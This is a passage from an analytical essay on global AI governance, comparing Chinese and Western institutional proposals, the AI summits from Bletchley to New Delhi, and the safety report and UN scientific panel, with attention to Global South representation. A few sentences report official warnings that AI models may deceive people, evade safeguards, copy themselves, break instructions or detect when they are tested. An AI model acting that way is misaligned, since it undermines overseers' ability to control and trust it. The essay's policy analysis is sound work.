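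Most of the roughly 44 organisations on the wider list of contributors are Chinese too, including Alibaba, Tencent and several state telecommunications companies. Only around ten are based outside China. Of these, the ones clearly based in the Global South are a Brazilian university, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and an Arab technology organisation. No institution from sub-Saharan Africa is listed. By the standard that critics apply to Oxford, this proposal was also designed for the world by people from a few places, though Russian, German and British contributors took part.

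Fudan University has taken a similar role in measuring AI governance. In July 2026 it released an index that judges international AI governance from the perspective of the Global South, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. A Fudan vice-president said that the university's reports showed the "perspective and stands of China and the Global South". This phrase implies that the two are natural partners, which the South African researcher in the Stanford study would have disputed. Fudan also launched a programme for visiting scholars from the South, which could give them more influence over the index or lead them to adopt a Chinese view of the South.

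### Do the Chinese designs differ in substance?

The Western and Chinese designs share many aims, and all of them promise safe AI and wider benefits. The Chinese designs cover safety as well as development. The World Internet Conference's framework, for example, has sections on malicious use and major global risks, and it describes loss of control as a danger that China's policies address.

Trager's scheme and the World Internet Conference's position differ most clearly on export controls. Under Trager's scheme, a state that fails to regulate AI could lose access to advanced chips. The World Internet Conference criticizes export controls and "technological blockades", which it says reduce countries' ability and willingness to cooperate. This position serves China's interests, since China is a target of American chip controls. But it would also appeal to a country like Kenya, which has no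 chip industry and would be subject to any ban.

WAICO also seems to require much less of its members. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A government can support that goal without licensing any companies. These light commitments probably made it easier to find 29 signatories, but they would also make it harder to stop a member from neglecting safety.

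China's most concrete offer is training. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Spread evenly over about 130 countries, that is fewer than eight places per country per year. The offer is more definite than those in the Western designs, which have no budget or government behind them, but it would not provide data centres.

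The two approaches therefore differ in substance as well as membership. The Western designers start with obligations and use trade and technology to enforce them, while China has started with membership and development and has so far attached few duties to either. Neither approach guarantees poorer states much control. Ethiopia's influence in WAICO will depend on how members vote, who pays the staff and whether China accepts decisions it opposes.

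### Who has the power to build an institution

The review essay *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) examines Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a recent book with more than 600 pages and over 3,000 footnotes. Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, finds only one substantive paragraph on the Global South and a few pages on China. Maas himself describes much of the international discussion as "underinclusive".

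One book may not represent the field, and Chesterman concedes that his own review may have the same fault. He also lists work that an author could draw on, including Nanjala Nyabola's book on digital politics in Kenya and edited volumes on responsible AI in Africa and the Global Majority. The omission is therefore partly due to what scholars of global institutions choose to read.

Maas often writes about what "we" should do about AI. Chesterman objects that this hides the differences between those who have power over the technology and those who don't. He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 states were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. Like Adan, he thinks the best argument for involving more countries may be that a regime has to be global to work.

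But Chesterman considers the power of private companies a bigger gap than the absence of some states. A few companies decide what to build, how fast and when to release it. Kenya could win a seat on the IAIO's board and still have no say in those decisions, and the same is true of many richer countries. Governments have some control, as American restrictions on chip exports show, but that control can change with an election. The Biden administration introduced broader export rules in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce them and moved to rescind them. A certification scheme that relied on American export policy would be vulnerable to the same kind of reversal.

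The narrow authorship of the 2023 designs may still have done harm, since more authors from countries like Kenya might have noticed what a strict import ban could do to data workers, or insisted on a definite voting rule. But the authors' locations don't explain why governments have built so little. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of the 2023 summit, but states did not create it. Chesterman writes that when UN members discussed AI institutions at their Summit of the Future in 2024, they didn't want anything ambitious and had little money for it. He thinks major changes to world institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War.

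## The AI summits and the network of safety institutes

Governments have held four AI summits, each of which ended in a non-binding declaration, but they have not built the certification body that Trager and colleagues designed. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. The declarations are short and public, and they list their signatories, so it is fairly easy to check who took part and which dangers they agreed to mention.

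### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain called the Bletchley meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-eight states and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. Twelve of the 28 states were in the Global South as traditionally defined: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

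In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories warned that people might deliberately misuse frontier models or lose control of them. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and thought "serious, even catastrophic, harm" possible. They also acknowledged risks in housing, employment and justice, and mentioned human rights, bias, privacy and the digital divide. Critics who say that Bletchley ignored everyday harms are therefore not quite right, but the signatories' agenda of shared evidence, safety tests and national policies addressed only frontier risks. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity.

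At the summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced a leaders' declaration and a longer ministerial statement, both reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten states and the EU signed the declaration. The ten were the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU signed the statement. They included Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the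 Seoul statement.

The ministers described the dangers in more detail than the Bletchley signatories had. They warned of models that could help armed groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. They also gave innovation and inclusivity their own headings beside safety, and recognised that AI tests should account for different cultures and languages.

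### Paris and New Delhi

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the declaration on 11 February 2025. HRD Australia's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain, which had started the summit series, and the United States did not sign this third declaration.

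The Paris signatories still wanted AI to be safe, but safety was one item in a long list that also included openness, inclusiveness and ethics. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, protect the environment and make AI good for workers. Their concern about market concentration is closer to Png's argument about who owns the infrastructure than anything in the first two declarations is. The summit also produced a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, led by France and two United Nations agencies. According to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), it had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and only ten countries.

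India, which had co-organised the Paris summit, held the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. Counts of the signatories to its declaration vary because some signed late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 signatories: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency).

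| | Signatories | Southern states | Dangers and concerns | New bodies or plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 states and the EU | 12 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI; cyber, biotechnology, disinformation | US safety institute announced |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 states and the EU | 1 | A broad range of risks, with a special duty on frontier developers | Plan for a network of safety institutes |
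| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 states and the EU | 11 | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Plan for risk thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries on the day | – | Market concentration, work, the environment | Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agency | 46 | Demands on energy and natural resources; "security aspects" | Voluntary charter, platforms and a science network |

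(The Southern totals leave out Armenia, Cyprus and Türkiye, which could go either way.)

### What changed when India was host

Many more Southern governments signed in New Delhi than at Bletchley. The number of African signatories rose from three to 12, and the number from Latin America and the Caribbean from two to 13. But the Southern share of signatories rose only from 43% to 51%, because the number of European signatories also rose, from nine to 35. Most African states still did not sign. Nigeria and Türkiye had signed at Bletchley and in Seoul but are not on the New Delhi list, and South Africa is not on any of the three lists.

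The subject of the summits changed more than their membership. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. Its signatories wrote about affordable access to AI, internet connections, skills, science and economic growth, with respect for national sovereignty. The African governments that endorsed a $60 billion AI fund in Kigali had much the same priorities. The part of the declaration closest to the Bletchley agenda is a paragraph on secure and trusted AI, in which the signatories recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry.

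The Indian declaration also omits human rights, bias and privacy, so its text addresses fairness researchers' concerns less than the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned all three. It does not mention data workers or the foreign ownership of data centres either, though a Southern host might have been expected to include these concerns, which decolonial scholars have raised.

Like the earlier summit declarations, the New Delhi text is not binding. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in its few pages. The signatories "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a collection of successful AI projects called the Global AI Impact Commons, and a network of scientific institutions. Diplomats use that phrase to acknowledge a document without committing to it. The declaration gives no budget for any of the three. Fortune judged the week strong on investment and weaker on binding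 commitments, and reported that some people who had hoped for a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings.

One summit in the Global South is too few to show whether risk disappeared from the New Delhi text because India was the host or because the politics had changed by 2026. The move away from frontier safety began before New Delhi. The United States had refused to sign in Paris, where the other governments called for more AI governance through a global dialogue. A text that both the United States and China could accept in 2026 was likely to be bland wherever the summit was held.

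### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The UN estimate that Chesterman cites comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body to the secretary-general. The body checked which of the 193 member states were party to seven international AI initiatives, and reported that seven states were party to all of them and 118 to none.

The seven initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement.

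| Initiatives a state was party to | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. One was in Eastern Europe, and none were in the group of Western states. According to slides based on the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, nine of the 118 were among the world's top 60 AI nations, so a lack of AI activity can't explain every absence.

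Because the initiatives included a G7 statement, which only G7 members could be party to, no more than seven states could have been party to all seven initiatives. The two states with six initiatives are not in the G7, so the G7 statement must be the one they missed. Without it, nine states would have been party to all six remaining initiatives. The figure of 118 would stay the same, since every G7 member was also party to the other texts.

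The count of 118 countries that took part in none of the seven initiatives depends on what the advisers left out. They excluded UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, two UN General Assembly resolutions and all regional agreements. They also did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the African Union or the EU. The General Assembly adopted the first resolution by consensus, so including it would arguably reduce the count to zero.

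The exclusion is still reasonable if the question is who gets into the smaller meetings, because a text that everyone accepts can't show that. But being a party, which here means having endorsed the text, is a weak measure of influence. It gives Rwanda as much credit for the Bletchley Declaration as Britain, which called the meeting. The advisers also had an interest in the result, because they went on to recommend new UN bodies to fill the gap. The advisers, who included Yi Zeng, were a much more varied group than the parties to most of the initiatives. According to the United Nations, they were 39 people from 33 countries, serving in a personal capacity.

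In October 2025, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still used this figure, describing seven countries as parties to "all the current significant" initiatives. That was wrong if the Paris declaration counts as significant, since two of the seven had refused to sign it.

The list of states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration allows a rough update of these counts. In the Asia-Pacific group, 10 states were party to at least one of the original seven initiatives and 24 endorsed the declaration, so at least 14 of the endorsers had been party to none. The same subtraction gives at least six such states in Africa and five in Latin America and the Caribbean. Counting New Delhi as an eighth initiative therefore lowers the number of states party to none from 118 to at most 93. All the G7 countries endorsed the declaration, so they would still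 be the only seven party to every initiative.

It is less clear why so many governments stayed away. Before the Paris summit, youth advocates from the campaign group Encode suggested three untested reasons why Southern countries might not take part: the hosts did not invite them, they lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda did not reflect their concerns (Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*). The longer list of signatories in New Delhi fits the first and third reasons, but Nigeria's absence shows that a change of agenda was not enough for everyone. Lack of staff seems a poor explanation for a missing signature, since Bhutan and the Gambia signed, but it could matter much more for the technical work that follows.

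Podar and colleagues suggest that hosts consult absent governments after each summit and let them propose agenda items for the next. They also want richer countries to help set up AI safety institutes in the Global South, beginning with a study of the obstacles. They fear that AI companies could move risky products to countries with weaker rules, as companies did with toxic waste in the 1980s and 1990s, when they shipped it to poorer states with weaker environmental laws until governments agreed on the Basel Convention.

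### The network of safety institutes

The summits' most practical result was a network through which government institutes could work together to test AI. The leaders in Seoul declared a shared ambition to create one among "key partners", which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported as an agreement to launch it. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", which was also dropped from the summit declaration two months later.

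Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who use the network's old name, count eleven members and say that only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South. The Seoul leaders' plan also had eleven signatories, but Kenya was not one of them.

The Southern share depends heavily on how Singapore is classified. Galdon Clavell and Magaard define the South by region and include all of South-East Asia, which gives two Southern members out of eleven, or 18%. Roger and colleagues define the South as countries outside the OECD, which would also include Singapore. A definition based on income would make Singapore Northern and halve the share to 9%, leaving only Kenya. Grouping countries by AI development and governance would also separate Singapore from most of the South. Zeng and colleagues put Singapore in the top category of their index, with China, the United States and Britain, and put India and South Africa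 in the lowest.

The Seoul leaders' plan included either one Southern state or none, depending on the definition of the Global South. Under either definition, no government in Latin America or South Asia is in the network by this count. India therefore hosted the fourth summit without belonging to the network planned at the second. China is not a member either, although Zeng's institute in Beijing uses the abbreviation "Beijing-AISI" and works on similar questions.

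Under the Seoul plan for joint work, members might share information about what models can do and where they fail, create tests and datasets together, and make their methods compatible. Ministers added guidelines for safety testing. The World Internet Conference describes joint testing of frontier models as part of the cooperation that followed.

The plan also mentioned monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" and covered systems already on sale. This counts against Galdon Clavell and Magaard's view of the institutes' mandates, at least as the founders intended them, but it does not show whether members have done any such monitoring. By Galdon Clavell and Magaard's figures, the institutes have average budgets of $10 million and a few dozen staff each, so they could not examine many welfare databases.

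### Did the Anglo-American centres set the agenda?

The dangers named at the Bletchley and Seoul summits are the ones that researchers in Oxford, Cambridge, London and the Bay Area had been writing about. There is less evidence that the researchers put them on the agenda than this overlap suggests.

The best-documented link between the research centres and the summits is the movement of staff. GovAI lists former fellows and employees who have gone on to work at the AI Security Institute, part of the British government, which hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second. But the list does not show whether any of them drafted a summit declaration, and some may have joined the institute after the first summit at Bletchley.

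Vocabulary is weaker evidence. The Bletchley signatories put "frontier" in quotation marks, as people often do with a term they have borrowed. Ho and colleagues had proposed a Commission on Frontier AI four months earlier, but they came from AI companies as well as universities, so officials could have picked up the word from either. The declaration has no footnotes showing its source. The origin of the Seoul plan to define thresholds for severe risk is similarly unclear, because the plan resembles the companies' own safety frameworks, on which GovAI gives advice.

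The summits also influenced researchers. Concordia, for example, followed the British summit in choosing the focus of its survey. If other researchers did the same, scholars and diplomats agreed partly because the scholars were following the diplomats.

The researchers' institutional designs had much less influence than their list of dangers. None of the declarations provides for certificates or trade bans like those in Trager's scheme. The network of institutes shares tests and information, which is closer to the safety research project that Ho and colleagues described, but far smaller.

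The New Delhi summit is the strongest evidence against the view that these centres control the agenda. Governments there adopted a declaration that does not mention risk, although GovAI had been growing fast and Oxford's initiative had met in the city beforehand.

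## The two international scientific panels on AI

The governments at Bletchley Park also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and the United Nations later set up a panel on AI with a much wider membership. Both summarise existing research for governments without recommending policies. Most of the Bletchley report's writers work in the United States or Britain, whereas half the UN panel's members come from the Global South. Comparing the two is one of the few ways to check whether a wider membership changes what experts tell governments.

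### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the safety report from the start. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updated the account of what AI models can do that October, and a November update by Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

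A team of 33 writers drafted the 2026 edition under Bengio. Another 24 people, mostly well-known academics, served as senior advisers. Governments and international organisations nominated a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which gave technical feedback on the draft. The writers had full discretion over the content, so advisers could not veto a passage. Bengio and colleagues describe no geographic rule for choosing the writers.

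The British government seems to bear much of the cost. Nine of the secretariat's 14 members work at Britain's AI Security Institute and the other five at Bengio's institute in Montreal. The Crown owns the copyright.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by consensus on 26 August 2025. In the same resolution it created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states, companies, academics and civil society. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must present a yearly report to the Dialogue, which has no power to regulate. The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. Governments outside the earlier AI initiatives can take part without an invitation from a host.

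Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*. He then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The selectors had to weigh expertise, gender, geography and levels of development, and to consider nominations from member states. The only firm geographic limit the UN mentions is a maximum of two members of any nationality, and no region has a fixed number of seats.

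The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists four donors to the panel's work: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy. All four are in the Global North, as were most funders of the South African index of responsible AI. The panel published the report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. A fuller report will follow in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

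### Who writes and who advises

The table below counts each person under the country where their listed institution has its headquarters, unless their published entry gives another location. A German at Meta is therefore counted under the United States, and an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya is counted under Kenya. The Global South has its traditional meaning, with separate rows for China and Türkiye. The last column sorts the UN panel's members by nationality instead. The safety report has no such column because it does not give its writers' nationalities.

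| | Safety report: writers | Safety report: senior advisers | UN panel, by workplace | UN panel, by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rest of the Global North | 7 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rest of the Global South | 0 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Türkiye | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Posts in both North and South | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
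| Location unclear | 3 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Total | 33 | 24 | 40 | 40 |

Two thirds of the safety report's writers work at American or British institutions, a slightly larger share than in the literature on catastrophic risk. Ten of the 11 writers in Britain work at organisations in Oxford or London, including GovAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in Beijing, is the only writer clearly based outside the Global North. Dafoe, Righetti, Toner and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the informal reviewers, so the criticism that the work comes from a small circle applies to this report more than to most.

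The Expert Advisory Panel is much more geographically diverse than the writing team. The 2026 edition lists 29 states that nominated panel members, and 13 of them (45%) are in the Global South, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Indonesia. The reviewers also included the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company. Describing the safety report as the work of experts from around the world is therefore accurate for its reviewers but misleading for its writers.

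The UN panel's members are formally the authors, but there is no record of who wrote which part. Three United Nations University staff members helped edit and draft the text, and answered to the panel on substance. The count for the UN panel therefore shows who took responsibility for the text, not necessarily who drafted it.

The UN panel is also less Southern by workplace than by nationality. Using the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least six of the 20 Southern nationals work for Northern institutions:

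- Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, at Princeton
- Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt, at ETH Zurich
- Rita Orji of Nigeria, at Dalhousie University in Canada
- Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, at Washington University in St. Louis
- Hoda Heidari of Iran, at Carnegie Mellon
- Bilal Mateen of Pakistan, at PATH, a health charity with its headquarters in Seattle

Two more members have ties to both the Global South and the Global North. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines, is also a professor at Columbia University. Tegawendé Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso and teaches in Luxembourg. Only three of the eight African members clearly work in Africa.

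The cap on nationality allows only two US nationals but does not limit how many members work at American institutions, which employ nine. A cap based on workplace would have spread the seats more widely, but it might also have excluded some of the African scientists with the strongest publication records, since many of the jobs are in the Global North.

The two bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are senior advisers to the safety report and members of the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN member, was India's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel in 2024 and 2025. (China's nominee in both years was Yi Zeng.)

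### What each report covers

The safety report covers only general-purpose AI. Its 2026 edition has eight chapters on risks: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy. None is about unequal access or language. Bengio and colleagues do note that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to fair access to computing power and data.

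The General Assembly gave the UN panel a wider subject, the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but excluded military uses. The panel divided its findings into seven areas, including health and farming, the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety. It also covered most of the concerns in the safety report, warning that AI agents may break their instructions, that models can detect when someone is testing them, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

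The UN report covers unequal access at much greater length. The panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. It defined the "AI divide" as a gap in the capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in access to it. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may be able to use AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. This is close to Png's argument about infrastructure, though the panel's remedies, such as a global fund and pooled investment, would leave current ownership mostly unchanged.

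(The panel also repeated the figure of 118 countries outside the main discussions of AI governance, which the New Delhi declaration had already made out of date.)

The panel gave concrete examples of harm related to language. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but AI developers train and test their models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and their safeguards may miss local forms of crime, such as fraud through East African mobile payment services. These last two findings link language to safety in the narrow sense, because a safeguard that works only in English is easy to get around.

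Both bodies treat labour as a major subject. The UN panel compared the United States, where employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, with Denmark, where researchers found almost no effect on workers. It concluded that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. The panel also warned that most studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

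The panel says almost nothing about the people who label data for AI companies. It mentions annotation as one stage in a supply chain that needs further study, and none of the thematic briefs it has planned so far is about data work. Half the panel's members come from the Global South, but its findings do not address these workers, who are one of the decolonial scholars' chief concerns.

### Did the wider membership change the findings?

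The UN report is broader, but its membership is only one possible reason. The two mandates also differ, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed theirs. Their 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which they say they dropped partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. A narrow group of writers was therefore able to cover several of the "Southern" topics when its mandate included them.

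The members' specialities also explain much of what the panel's text covers. Its main source on neglected languages is a paper co-written by one of the members, Anna Korhonen, a Finnish professor at Cambridge. Its section on children's rights draws on the work of Sonia Livingstone, a member from the London School of Economics. Tuka Alhanai, who works in Abu Dhabi, co-wrote one of the studies it cites on African languages. The choice of members therefore probably affected the text, but a linguist or an expert on childhood from a Northern university could bring in a neglected subject as well as a Southern member could.

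The two reports are also not independent of each other. The UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly and shares its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for clear evidence but may choose badly if they act early. Bengio heads both bodies, so their agreement on loss of control is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

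Still, the agreement is some evidence of what Southern scientists think. Ressa said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported. Members did not have to endorse every point, but a bloc of 20 Southern nationals could presumably have kept loss of control out of the summary if they had thought it a Western obsession. The summary included it, and Ressa herself told reporters that "control is not guaranteed". The diplomats in New Delhi had left out risk altogether five months earlier. Scientists from the South seem more willing to address the subject than the politics of the summits would suggest.

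The available research is the strongest limit on what widening a panel's membership can change. Both bodies summarise existing studies, and the UN panel says the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. A member from Uganda can point out that nobody has studied informal traders in Kampala, and the panel can list the gap, as it did for several subjects, but it can't report results until someone does the study. Funding that study would probably improve the next report more than adding another seat to the panel.

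### The case for and against regional balance

Supporters of geographic balance want governments to trust the evidence. A ministry that had no part in choosing the experts can easily dismiss an inconvenient finding as foreign. Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes such bodies as balancing political legitimacy against scientific credibility, and warns that they lose authority when the balance fails. Oweke knows the demand for legitimacy first-hand, having negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

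They also expect members from more places to notice more. The UN panel's health examples support this. In India, AI screening for diabetic eye disease helped thousands of patients because a network of clinics could already treat them. An expert who had seen only the model's accuracy scores would have missed the clinics' role.

The main objection to geographic balance is that it reduces the panel's expertise. The 40 members, of 37 nationalities, have to cover fields from machine learning to crops. Only two of their biographies, those of Qinghua Lu of Australia and Maximilian Nickel of Germany, mention AI safety or alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), and only Leslie Teo's mentions economics. The biographies are two or three sentences long and leave a lot out, including much of Bengio's recent work on safety. Coverage of these fields is still thin, but it would be hard to blame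 this on members from the Global South, since the two Americans work on data mining for science and on computational linguistics, and the Spanish member is a quantum physicist.

Balancing membership between states also represents their populations unevenly. India has one member, and so does Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 inhabitants.

Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* says that the panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. For its latest full assessment, the climate panel selected 721 authors from 90 countries. By its own count, 44% came from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 37% in the previous round. The volume on physical science alone had 234 places, enough to include a dozen specialists from Germany and still have room for Bangladesh. The AI panel has only 40 places, so each choice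 leaves less room for other experts or countries, and much of the conflict between balance and expertise comes from this small size. The General Assembly has partly addressed the problem by letting the panel form working groups and consult outside experts.

The climate panel, with its 44%, also shows that wide authorship is compatible with scientific standing, since few people dismiss its reports as amateurish. But the panel has had decades to build up its pool of authors since it was founded in 1988. Climate scientists also had shared measurements to debate, whereas AI researchers depend on companies for much of their information about the most capable models.

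A second objection concerns political control. In the climate panel, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it awkward for them to disown the summary later, but it also lets a determined delegation weaken the wording. States appoint the AI panel's members, but the members serve in a personal capacity and the UN does not have to approve their findings. Governments can still shape the panel through nominations, the three-year terms and the mandate. The clearest example is the exclusion of military AI, which keeps some of the most dangerous uses out of a report on AI's risks.

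Governments are also involved in the safety report. Its foreign advisers have included Canada's chief science adviser and France's national coordinator for AI, and a British government body runs most of the secretariat. Companies have closer ties to the UN panel, whose members include employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The panel's members must disclose conflicts of interest but can keep their jobs. Nobody from a leading AI company helped write the safety report, although several such companies reviewed the draft. If Chesterman is right that corporate power is the bigger problem, a rule on conflicts of interest matters at least as much as one on nationality.

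The United States, the country with the most computing power, has backed neither panel. The 2026 safety report does not list it among the states that nominated an adviser. At the UN, it asked for a recorded vote on the UN panel's members and objected that the mandate went too far, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.
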